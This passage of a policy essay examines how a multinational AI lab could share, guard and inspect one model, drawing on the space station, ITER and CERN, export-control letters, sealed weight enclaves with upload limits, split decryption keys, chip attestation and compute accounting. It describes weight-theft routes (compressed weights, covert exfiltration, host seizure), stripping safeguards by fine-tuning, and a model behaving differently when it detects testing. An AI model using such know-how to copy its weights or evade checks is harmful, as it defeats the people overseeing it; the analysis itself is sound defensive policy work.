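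A European engineer whose module attaches to an American one needs to know the size of the port, the loads it can bear, the voltage of the power supply and anything that might catch fire. He doesn't need to know how the Americans made the seals.

A partner can mark data as export-controlled, proprietary or classified. The recipient may use export-controlled or proprietary data only for its duties on the station, and needs written permission to pass them to anyone except its own contractors. Classified data can be transferred only if both sides agree, and the recipient must protect them at least as well as the sender does. Data sent to ESA go to all the participating European states unless the sender specifies otherwise, so a partner that trusts some ESA members more than others has to restrict each transfer. Article 19 provides for no inspectors, so compliance depends largely on the partners'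 good faith and their contracts with suppliers.

The Space Station agreement doesn't require anyone to break national export law. NASA had to follow US export law, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) also describes its duty to transfer the technology the programme needed. These obligations could conflict, and members of Congress doubted at the time that the safeguards were adequate. NASA held export licences for station technology and equipment, and also planned to export encryption technology.

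Congress has been much stricter about China, which was never a partner in the space station. Since 2011 the Wolf Amendment, a clause in NASA's annual funding law, has barred the agency from working bilaterally with China or Chinese-owned companies without specific authorization. NASA can get an exception if it certifies, after consulting the FBI, that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. In 2013 staff at one NASA centre read the law so broadly that they turned away Chinese nationals, including some who worked at American universities, from an astronomy conference. NASA reversed the decision after other astronomers threatened a boycott. Officials tend to make this kind of mistake when they can be penalized only for sharing too much.

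### ITER: rights in old and new knowledge

ITER's members are the European Union's nuclear body Euratom, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. No other project in this comparison has both the United States and China as full members. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) allows members to use material, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes, and bars them from passing any of it to outsiders for weapons or other military uses. It doesn't restrict what a member develops independently. As with the station, national export laws take precedence over any duty to share.

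ITER's members contribute mostly by building parts, rather than pooling their money and having one organization buy everything, because several of them wanted their own industries to learn how to build a reactor. The annex on intellectual property (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) therefore separates background knowledge, which a member had before the agreement or developed outside it, from generated knowledge, which comes from the project itself.

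An ITER member owns what it invents in the project, but must license it free to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion, on terms at least as good as it gives anyone else. Background trade secrets have much stronger protection. The owner must let the ITER organization use whatever it needs to build, repair and safely operate the machine. For another member's public research, the owner only has to make its best efforts either to license the secret or to sell the finished part. A company with a special way of making superconducting cable can therefore deliver the cable and keep the method secret.

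Companies have a reason to describe a new method as an old one, or to finish developing it in a separate project. ITER's main safeguard against this is record-keeping. *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* (Takano, 2016) describes a database where members and contractors declare both kinds of knowledge, and an annual meeting where specialists discuss it. However, the database only includes what members and contractors have declared.

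Building in parts has also been slow. In 2022 ITER disclosed that sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel did not match closely enough for the planned welding, and the repairs contributed to years of delay.

The treaty has no clause for expelling a member. Any member except the host can withdraw once the agreement has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its share of the construction cost, and existing licences continue. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) reports that Russia was still taking part in September 2026, despite EU sanctions, and that Brussels was uneasy about relying on Russian expertise and technology. When every member supplies parts that the others lack, the others cannot easily remove one. This protects an unpopular member, and it might also discourage cheating by a member that needs the others' parts as much as they need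 its own.

### CERN: very little to steal

CERN's founding convention of 1953 bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. Physicists from rival states could therefore work there during the Cold War without much argument about who was allowed to read what. Experimental teams keep data to themselves for a time, mostly so they can check the analysis and publish first.

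CERN suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The two also had a five-year cooperation agreement that renewed automatically unless one side gave six months' notice. In December 2023 CERN's council decided to let the agreement lapse on 30 November 2024, according to CERN (2023). Because Russia was never a member state, the case is better evidence about dropping an outside partner than about expelling a member.

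The council cut ties with institutions rather than nationalities, so its resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, did not affect Russian scientists who worked for institutes elsewhere. Chemistry World (2024) reported that roughly 500 people would lose access. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reported that about 90 had found new posts in Europe or the United States and could stay. Some had signed statements against the Russian government and could not safely go home. About 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to CERN's data for a year to finish their theses.

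CERN and its partners also had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in funding for running the experiments, and 50 million francs' worth of planned equipment. Teams spent months moving tasks and know-how from Russian groups to others. The main worry was that CERN would lose knowledge when the Russians left, but an AI lab would worry at least as much about what departing researchers took with them.

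The break was also incomplete. CERN kept its separate agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international organization near Moscow whose staff are 93 per cent Russian, although it allowed no new joint projects. Nor could CERN take back what Russian institutes had already learned. CERN's *Russian Federation* records that their computing centres had supported all four of the largest experiments at its main accelerator. CERN could tolerate this because it had planned to publish the results anyway. An AI lab could hardly give departing students another year with unreleased model weights.

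### When training mixes everyone's work

| Project | How it handles knowledge | What partners can keep private | After a partner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station | Shares interface data and marks the rest | Detailed design and manufacturing data | It must still protect the data it received |
| ITER | Sets rights in old and new knowledge | Background manufacturing secrets | Existing licences continue |
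| CERN | Publishes results | Little beyond unpublished data | It loses access but can read what CERN publishes |

The Space Station's method would suit much of the hardware around a model. One member could supply the cooling system and another the power equipment, and neither would need the other's manufacturing methods. The method doesn't suit the model itself, because training mixes every member's contribution into the same weights. No separate part of the weights contains the French data or the Korean training method, so a member that leaves can't take its contribution with it, and the others can't easily remove that contribution.

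One partial exception is FlexOlmo, a model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, built in 2025. It lets data owners train separate modules from a shared starting point and contribute them without handing over the data. Whoever runs the model can include or leave out any module. It isn't clear that this would work as well for a frontier model, and anyone who holds a module's weights can still copy them.

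ITER's rules are a better fit because they cover work that can't be divided among members. Under the annex in the Official Journal of the European Union, members jointly own a creation when its features can't be separated, and they must agree on how to use it. Inventions by ITER's staff belong to the organization, which licenses them to every member. An AI lab could likewise own the weights and license their use, but its members should settle the terms before training starts, because afterwards one of them might have a working model and little reason to compromise.

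A member could also keep some training methods secret the way ITER's suppliers do. It could prepare a dataset with its own filtering software and deliver only the finished data. This would work poorly for methods that the lab's researchers have to run and adjust themselves, because they would learn the methods by using them. The other members would also have to worry about what that member had put into the data.

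Legal rights don't stop anyone from copying a file, and breaches would be harder to detect in AI than in fusion. A country that misused ITER's designs would have to build a very large machine, probably with foreign suppliers who might reveal it, but a defence ministry could run stolen weights in an ordinary-looking data centre.

CERN's approach would remove the motive for theft by giving everyone the model. It would suit a lab like Taylor and Tan's "Airbus for AI", which would release its base models anyway, but not a lab whose model could find ways to break into computer systems. CERN's ban on military work would also be hard to copy, since a model that writes good software is useful to an army even if nobody trained it for military use. A more secretive lab could still publish its safety tests and much of its research on preventing accidents, which would leave less for the control plan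 to cover.

### How export rules treat weights and know-how

In January 2025, BIS's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the American control list. The entry covered those trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' analysis. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, noted that the rule exempted models whose weights were already widely available and closed models weaker than the best open ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and on 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the change.

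A lab still can't send weights wherever it likes. General restrictions on embargoed countries and some military users apply, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. It did so on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that the requirement covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not block only foreigners at such short notice, and switched the models off for everyone.

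The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later, after a review, the department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

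The letter's legal basis was doubtful. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it novel to treat a model as controlled technology and access to one as an export. BIS had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export if the user received no code or technology. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government's reversal may have left the court with little to decide.

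The November rule partly narrows BIS's old position on remote access, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that will provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. This requirement would matter to a lab with a Chinese member if the lab rented computing power abroad. The rule doesn't settle whether a member that only sends questions to a hosted model is receiving an export.

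AI know-how is even less clearly covered. American law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and a training recipe could meet that definition. But a recipe needs a specific licence only if a list entry, a general restriction or a letter from the government covers it. No list entry appears to cover ordinary methods for training large models. Know-how about making advanced chips, by contrast, has had its own controls for years. Other members would bring their own rules. China, for example, added personalized recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports in 2020, which gave it a say over any sale of TikTok.

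A joint AI lab that copied the Space Station and ITER treaties would let each member's export law override its duty to share. If the lab's weights were in the United States, a letter like the one in June could lock the other members' staff out of a model they had helped pay for. The members could ask the host for a standing licence covering all accredited staff and a minimum notice period before any change. The host would probably resist the notice period more, because it would want to act fast if someone found a dangerous flaw. Its legislature could also override both promises, as Congress did with the McMahon Act.

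## One secured copy of the weights: sealed data centres, split keys and the host state

In June 2026 the American government shut foreigners out of two of Anthropic's models by sending the company a letter, which it obeyed. A state that hosts a joint lab's data centre could also send police or soldiers. How much it gained would depend on who held the weights and the decryption key. The members have three basic choices.

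| Custody | How members use the model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every member holds a copy | Each runs its own | A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy, and any member can retrain the model |
| One site holds the only copy | They send questions and receive answers | The host state controls the building |
| The members jointly hold the key | The lab runs the model once enough members agree | The weights are unencrypted while the model runs |

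A jointly held key usually comes on top of a central site, since the model still has to run somewhere.

### A copy for every member

Goldstein and Salib come closest to proposing a copy for every member. Their case for a US–China lab starts from the fact that a country can give away a model, unlike a missile, and still use it as before. Whoever is ahead could therefore let the other catch up at once. They think this would remove the worst danger of an AI race, which is that the country falling behind attacks before its rival gains a permanent military advantage.

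A promise to share models wouldn't be credible, because either country could hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib instead propose merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and giving the new lab the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. As long as the lab stayed ahead, neither government would need to fear that the other had a better model. The lab would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also split the computing power for running models roughly equally, since a model is of little use to a country with a ten-thousandth of its rival's chips. Goldstein and Salib consider leaks of ideas between the American and Chinese researchers "a feature" of the arrangement.

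Two national versions running on two national sets of chips imply a copy of the weights in each country. The article doesn't discuss theft by outsiders, who would have two targets instead of one. Each extra copy adds risk, as each separate vetting system does in NATO. If each copy had a 5 per cent chance of theft in a given year, the chance of losing at least one would be almost 10 per cent with two independently guarded copies and 37 per cent with nine.

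*AI Security Priorities* explains why a thief could easily remove the model's safeguards. Many safeguards are in the weights, and researchers have removed them with relatively few training examples without reducing the models' abilities. A group that stole either national version could spread a copy without safeguards, and neither government could recall it. Each partner could also remove the safeguards from its own version, which weakens Goldstein and Salib's argument that a joint lab would handle the risk of uncontrollable AI more responsibly than two countries racing each other.

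Copies also bring back the credibility problem. Either partner could train the joint model further in a secret data centre and overtake the lab. The lab would find it much harder to stay the best in the world if its rivals could start from its latest model. The United States and China might still insist on copies, because neither would want the only one on the other's territory.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a more controlled version for a group of American allies. The project would send the weights securely to licensed companies or agencies in each member country. These licensees would adapt the model and sell access to it there. Belfield compares this to a central enrichment plant that ships low-enriched uranium to power stations while inspectors watch for diversion. Monitors would have to make sure that no licensee copied the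 model or trained dangerous abilities into it. Their job would be harder than that of nuclear inspectors, who can weigh the uranium and notice that some is missing, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

### One building with a narrow exit

Belfield's other option is to keep the weights at a central site and let users in every member country query the model over a network. This lowers the risk of theft and misuse, though local copies would answer faster. The site would be in the United States, and American security agencies would run its physical, computer and personnel security. Belfield still rates an allied project as less secure than a purely American one, but more secure than a private company.

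In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues describe in detail how to protect such a site. They put the weights in a weight enclave, an isolated group of machines inside a single building. Training, answering questions and research into the model's inner workings all happen there because they need direct access to the weights. Nobody may write and run a new program inside the enclave. Engineers write their code elsewhere, and the machines run it only once it has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature.

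The draft's limit on outgoing data is built into the hardware of the enclave's connection, so software can't raise it. This works because a model is normally much larger than the answers people need from it. Thiergart and colleagues leave each lab to calculate its own limit.

Suppose the model takes up one terabyte, or a trillion bytes. It answers in tokens, the units in which models read and write text, each about three quarters of an English word. If each token takes four bytes to send, the limit works out as follows.

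| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy the whole model | Text the link can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kilobytes a second | 3.2 years | 2,500 tokens a second |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 116 days | 25,000 tokens a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | 12 days | 250,000 tokens a second |

At 10 kilobytes a second, the link could serve about 10,000 officials each receiving 15,000 words a day. But it could support only 50 AI agents each sending 50 tokens a second, and members would probably want many more. Heavier use would require a faster link, which weakens the protection. At any speed, a link that has sent 250 billion tokens could instead have sent one full copy of the model.

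A thief could rarely use the link's full capacity. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early and detailed case for the idea, points out that he would probably have to hide the data in answers to real users, who might notice something wrong. Its author guessed in 2024 that such limits had a 25 per cent chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break in physically, and a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence. AI companies have begun to use them. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* disclosed in May 2025 that the company had preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights, and that two people had to approve any access to the weights. These measures were mainly meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers.

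A lab can get more use out of a slow link by sending less. It can keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and release only the final answer. It can also compress the text using a weaker model whose theft it could tolerate. Identical copies of the weaker model run on both sides of the boundary and predict each next word, and the enclave sends only corrections to the predictions.

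*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real chatbot conversations. A small model with extra training on the relevant topic compressed the text to about 9 per cent of its original size, half the size it reached without that training. This is roughly 1.5 bits per token instead of the 32 assumed above, so a link of 10 kilobytes a second could carry about 50,000 tokens a second. Redwood Research had hoped that 0.1 bits per token might be possible.

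Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an attacker could also compress the weights, by 16 to 100 times, which would shorten the copying times in proportion. If a lab compressed its text twentyfold and lowered its speed limit by the same factor, it would offset 16-fold compression of the weights but not 100-fold.

Rinberg and colleagues also tried a much stricter limit, allowing the strong model to send out only yes-or-no answers. A weaker model outside attempts a problem, sends in ten questions about its own solution and uses the answers to revise it. Those answers, ten bits in total, helped the weaker model solve problems that it had failed and stronger models had solved, 23 to 72 per cent of them on easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on harder ones. On the easier tests it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions,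 so much of the gain there came from checking its work. A joint lab could reserve this method for its most dangerous model, but members that had paid for that model would probably find yes-or-no answers a poor substitute for full ones.

The lab can also watch what leaves the enclave. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends letting messages out only in reply to incoming ones. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from MIRI, an AI safety institute in California, describes a check in which separate computers rerun logged questions and confirm that the answers match. Redwood Research suggests attaching several independently made meters to the outgoing cable. In a joint lab, each member could build one. A device that only counts bytes is simple enough for the other members to examine, and it reveals nothing about the model.

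Members would find the full SL5 design inconvenient. The network around the enclave is not connected to the internet. Offices in other countries can join it over encrypted links only if they meet the same building standard, so a German ministry would need a shielded room in Berlin, without wireless devices, to ask the model a question. Every link would need two encryption devices from different makers, in case one had a flaw. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether even this would keep a capable state out of a long-distance connection.

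Limits on data transfer speed protect the weights from theft over the network, but not from whoever controls the building. Redwood Research would therefore give the data centre a single entrance and thick concrete walls, search everyone who leaves, and have staff work in groups of five who watch one another. It also notes that an intruder could do serious harm by using the model on site without copying it. A host state that controlled the guards and the doors could do the same.

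### A key that no member holds alone

Forethought proposes limiting the host's power by splitting control of the weights, "if technically feasible", among nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Each would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require two thirds of the founders to agree. Half the project's computing power would be in the United States, and the split is mainly meant to stop the American government from taking over once the project has built AI that can do nearly every job.

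Storing encrypted weights this way is feasible because the lab can encrypt the whole file with one key and then split the key, which is just a long number. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, is easiest to understand with small numbers.

Suppose three members want any two of them to be able to recover a secret key, the number 5. A computer picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line 5 + 3x. It calculates modulo 17, so it divides each result by 17 and keeps the remainder. Member A receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 8. Member B receives 11, the value at x = 2, and member C receives 14, the value at x = 3. The computer then erases the secret and the slope.

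Any two members can reconstruct the line. A and C see that it rises by 6 between x = 1 and x = 3, so its slope is 3. They subtract 3 from A's share of 8 to get the value at x = 0, which is the secret, 5. A alone knows only that the line has the value 8 at x = 1. A secret of 0 with a slope of 8 would produce that share, and so would a secret of 12 with a slope of 13, because 12 + 13 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits A's share with exactly one slope, so A learns nothing from the share about which secret is right.

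A real key has nearly 80 digits, and a higher threshold requires a curve instead of a line. To require six of the nine founders, the computer uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Any six founders can unlock the weights, and any four can prevent it by refusing. If three lost their shares, the other six could still unlock the weights. Raising the threshold to eight would make it harder for some founders to unlock the weights without the others' knowledge, but any two governments could then stop the lab from using its own model.

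The key would also distribute power differently from Forethought's voting rules. The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, enough to block any major decision, but only one share of the key. The other eight founders, with a combined 15 per cent of the equity, could unlock the weights without American consent. The five English-speaking founders, which already share intelligence, would need only one more partner to do the same.

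### If the host takes the building

A split key protects the weights in storage, but the model can't answer questions while they are encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues point out that sensitive data has to be unencrypted during a computation, which makes the cores of the chips an attractive target. Once six founders had unlocked the model, it might stay loaded for months. A host that seized the data centre during that time wouldn't need anyone's share of the key.

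The host state might not need soldiers to seize the model. It could order the operators, under its own law, to lock out foreign staff, remove the limit on outgoing data and keep the model running. A treaty could make the lab's premises inviolable, as UN premises are, but the other members could do little to enforce it. Urenco's black boxes offer little reassurance, since they have never been tested against a host willing to seize them.

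Forethought proposes kill switches that the leaders of all nine founding members can use, but doesn't explain how they would work. If a switch sends a shutdown command over the network, the host can block it by cutting the cable first. The lab could instead design the chips to stop unless they regularly receive fresh permission signed by the other members. Cutting the cable would then shut the model down, but so would an ordinary network failure.

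The members would also have to decide how many of them must agree to stop the model. If any one government could do it alone, a single angry member could stop the model for all nine, and a hacker would need to break into only one of nine offices to do the same. If six had to agree, the host might finish copying the weights before they decided. A shutdown switch can't delete a copy that the host has already moved to its own chips, and the United States has more chips than any other member.

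A kill switch would probably work better against quieter abuses, such as the host secretly giving its own army extra use of the model, if the other members found out. They could stop the model, demand an explanation and refuse to start it again.

### Trusting the chips and their maker

Both the split key and the kill switch would be much stronger if the chips enforced the members' rules. The members could then release their shares of the key only to a chip that proved its identity and what software it was running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with that key. A member in another country can check the signature without trusting the host's computers. The weights would travel encrypted and become readable only inside the chip. A member could refuse its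 share to any chip whose software lacked the agreed speed limit or accepted orders from the host alone.

Cloud companies and chip makers already sell part of this as confidential computing, which runs a program in an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's administrator can't read. *AI Security Priorities* lists it among the most important projects in AI security, but finds no common standard for checking attestations from different makers. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the ordinary processor beside them for part of their protection, and that makers of commercial AI chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. A company that rents space in someone else's data centre might accept these gaps, but they matter more when the suspect is the host government, which could take the chips to a laboratory and work on them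 for as long as it liked.

Attestation also shifts much of the members' trust from the host to the chip manufacturer. Someone who altered the chips during production could install a backdoor that bypassed every other protection. A manufacturer that issues identity keys could also give one to an ordinary computer, which would then pass as a genuine chip and receive the weights. If the lab were in the United States and used American-made chips, the same government would have legal power over both the building and the company vouching for the chips.

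The members could X-ray samples, test them electrically and analyse their materials, as Thiergart and colleagues recommend, but modern chips have billions of parts and a small change is easy to miss. The SL5 draft addresses this problem for network encryption by using two devices from different makers. That is much harder with AI chips because few companies make good ones.

Better hardware may arrive in a few years. *AI Security Priorities* proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the computing on them. It would accept questions and return answers, but have no operating system and no command for reading out the weights. It would erase its contents if someone tried to open it. The report suggests aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 per cent. It cites estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop casings that can resist attacks by a state,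 and puts a complete module several years away.

A module like this would suit a joint lab better than anything now on sale. A host that broke one open would destroy its own copy, and the other members could load the encrypted file onto modules in another country. The attack would interrupt the service without giving the host the weights. The protection might only delay a patient government, though. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that many technical safeguards would struggle to survive years of open subversion. A host that had seized thousands of modules could ruin most of them while learning how to open the rest. The members would also need a way to make the modules stop responding to queries, since the host could otherwise keep using the model normally.

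### Sites in several states

Forethought would put half the project's computing power in founding countries other than the United States. If the American government seized its half, the other eight founders would have more than enough key shares to unlock the stored weights and carry on at their own sites. This would prevent a monopoly, the outcome Forethought fears most, and might make a seizure hardly worthwhile. It wouldn't prevent theft, because the United States would still have a working copy from the machines it had seized. Every complete copy also gives another host the same opportunity, so Germany or Japan could seize the model as well.

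The lab could avoid this by giving each country only some of the model's layers, the stages that turn a question into an answer. A host that raided its site would then get only part of the model. The members would depend on one another much as ITER's do. But the sites would have to exchange far more data than the finished text contains. A large model might pass 16,000 numbers from one site to the next for every token. At two bytes each, that is 32 kilobytes per token, or 80 megabytes a second for the 2,500 tokens a second in the earlier example. A thief who controlled a link that fast could copy a terabyte in three and a half hours. The SL5 draft forbids direct network connections between weight enclaves for this kind of reason.

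Training across borders is also difficult. Belfield expects a federated cluster, in which data centres in several countries act as one, to be less efficient, more expensive, less secure and harder to monitor. In one experiment that Belfield cites, a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train this way. Under SL5 rules, the sites would have to exchange most of their data on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day for some types of training, but say that other types may be impossible. A joint lab would therefore probably train its model in one country and then send encrypted copies to the others. For a time, the country that did the training would be the only one with the newest model in usable form.

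The members would have to choose the host country carefully. A small state with few AI chips of its own would gain less from seizing the weights, because it couldn't run the model for many users once its partners stopped supplying hardware. But it would also be less able to resist a powerful neighbour that wanted the weights. Belfield prefers the United States because it has the energy, companies and security services to run the site. Those advantages would also make it the member best able to keep running the model after shutting the others out.

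## How members could inspect a model they are not allowed to copy

If one country hosts the only working copy of the model, the other members will want evidence that the model is safe, that it treats them impartially and that the host uses it only as agreed. The best evidence would come from studying the weights and training records. But people who can study those freely can also learn how to copy the model or build a similar one.

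### The trade-off in arms control

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this kind of conflict is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons. Inspections have to be thorough enough to deter cheating, but they can't reveal so much that the inspecting side would gain more from exploiting the information than from keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both requirements.

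A simplified version of their model shows how thorough inspections need to be. Suppose the host considers secretly training a military version of the joint model. The attempt lowers its payoff by 1 unit and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding before the next inspection. Success is worth 40, keeping its place in the lab is worth 10, and losing that place leaves it with nothing. Without inspections, cheating is worth 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 15 on average, compared with 10 for staying honest. If inspectors catch an unfinished attempt with probability p, the value of cheating falls to 15 − 8p, which is below 10 when p exceeds 62.5 per cent, so the inspections don't have to be perfect. But if inspections that thorough also let a partner copy the weights, and the copy is worth more to that partner than the partnership, the host will refuse them.

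Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily watch under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because inspectors would have had to enter each country, and Britain's Admiralty feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1987, after the Americans devised a narrower check. A sensor at a missile plant would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

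Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, apply the same reasoning to AI and place it in a "dead zone" where arms control fails. They think military AI will look so much like civilian AI that inspectors will need deep access, and that states will use AI in so many systems that this access will expose other secrets.

Inspection probably has better prospects in a joint lab than under a treaty on military AI. According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off between inspection and secrecy is milder where a site holds few other secrets. Members could keep their weapons programmes out of a purpose-built lab, then let one another count chips and test locks there at little risk. The model itself is harder to inspect because inspectors need to examine the very thing the lab wants to protect, whereas they could measure a battleship's guns without gaining a copy of the ship.

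### Five kinds of access

| Access | What a member can check | What it can't check | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports and logs | Whether the records of computing time and access add up | Whether the records are true, or how the model behaves | Training plans, and perhaps other members' questions |
| Questions through an interface | How the model answers them | Whether everyone gets the same model | Text that can train an imitation |
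| Its own tests at the secured site | How an identified version behaves, with or without safeguards | Behaviour that the tests don't trigger | The results, and sometimes the tests |
| Study of the internals on site | Some of the causes of the model's behaviour | That nothing harmful remains hidden | The model's design, in the inspectors' heads |
| A full copy | Almost anything its experts know how to test | What the other members do with the model | Everything |

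Logs are most useful for detecting secret training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method it calls compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips do and inspectors rerun samples of the work on computers that both sides trust. The data centre then has to show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. But a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so even a log that covers 99 per cent of them leaves 72,000 unexplained, which could be enough to adapt a finished model to a forbidden purpose.

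A member can learn how a model behaves by querying it through an interface, but the host could connect inspectors to a well-behaved version and keep a different one for its army. Cryptography may eventually solve this problem. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) describes how a bank could prove to an auditor that a credit score came from a particular model without revealing the model's parameters. Frontier models are much larger than credit-scoring models, and Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that such proofs are still too inefficient for checking large training runs.

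At the secured site, inspectors can confirm which version of the model they are testing, switch off its safeguards, and ask far more questions than the outgoing link would carry. But they need to keep their questions secret from the host, which could otherwise train the model to answer them well. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) criticizes several earlier proposals for overlooking this, including some that would let the model's owner read and approve every line of the inspectors' code.

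Inspectors can study the model's internals by recording which parts of the network become active as it works, or by changing those parts to see what happens. This could reveal that the model recognizes a test and behaves differently during it, which its answers alone might not show. Researchers only partly understand these internal patterns, so finding no problem is reassuring but proves little. The inspectors also learn how the lab built the model.

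A member with a full copy of the model can test it without the host's cooperation. But the member still can't see how the host uses its own copy, so even a full copy would not reveal a violation such as the host using the model for weapons work.

### What a member can take by asking questions

Members who can question a model through an interface could distill it, meaning they could train another model on its answers. The most detailed official account of distillation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies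 allegedly hid their activity by using resellers and shared subscriptions, and switched to another route when a provider blocked them. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

That conclusion may be too strong, and at least one detail looks wrong. The agencies date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of sources includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released only in September 2025. Google has also reported frequent attempts by researchers and by private companies all over the world, so China isn't the only source.

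A member government whose officials used the joint lab's model every day could save the answers they received, without needing resellers or false accounts. Even the slowest link in the earlier example could carry a billion tokens of ordinary answers in less than five days. The government would still need its own chips and a reasonably good model to train on those answers, and the imitation would probably fall short of the original, especially if the lab released only final answers and not the model's reasoning.

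A joint lab would find some of the agencies' advice to American companies hard to follow. It could look for unusual accounts and share information about them, but the agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the stolen text is worth less. In a joint lab, this would mean secretly giving a co-owner worse answers. Inspectors would probably receive altered answers too, because they ask thousands of varied questions in a short time, as distillers do. They might then report faults that the lab itself had introduced.

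A lab might do better to permit some distillation. Its members could agree that each may train small models on the model's answers for declared purposes, such as translation, and treat anything larger as a breach. Breaches would be hard to detect, but a member has less reason to commit one if it can legally get most of what it needs.

### A green light or a red light

Nuclear weapons experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, so a detector beside a closed container can confirm that it holds plutonium. The full measurement would also reveal details of the warhead's design. Engineers therefore place an "information barrier" between the detector and the inspector. A sealed computer compares the measurement with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and shows the inspector only a green or red light. The United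 States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment of this kind from 1996 to 2002, but no treaty has yet used it to verify warheads.

Both sides have to trust the box. The warhead's owner worries that it secretly stores the measurement, and the inspectors worry that the owner has rigged the light to stay green. One remedy is to build ten identical boxes. The inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle, while the used box stays with the owner. If the owner has rigged one box, there is a 90 per cent chance that the inspectors will take it apart. If the owner has rigged more than one, they are certain to take apart at least one of them. This works only if the inspectors can recognize a rigged box, which is much easier with a simple detector than with an AI chip.

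### One test from submission to result

A joint lab could test a model the same way. Suppose the United States hosts the model, which Japan suspects of favouring American interests in trade disputes.

1. Japan writes 500 imaginary disputes, each in two versions with the American and Japanese roles swapped. The model has to settle each dispute by naming a sum of money, so grading takes only arithmetic.
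2. The members agree that the model fails if the United States comes out ahead in more than 275 of the 500 pairs. Every member may read the grading program, but only Japan sees the disputes.
3. Japan gives the lab a digital fingerprint of its file, a short number that would change if anyone altered the disputes. The lab does the same for the weights, and inspectors confirm that the fingerprint matches the model that members actually use.
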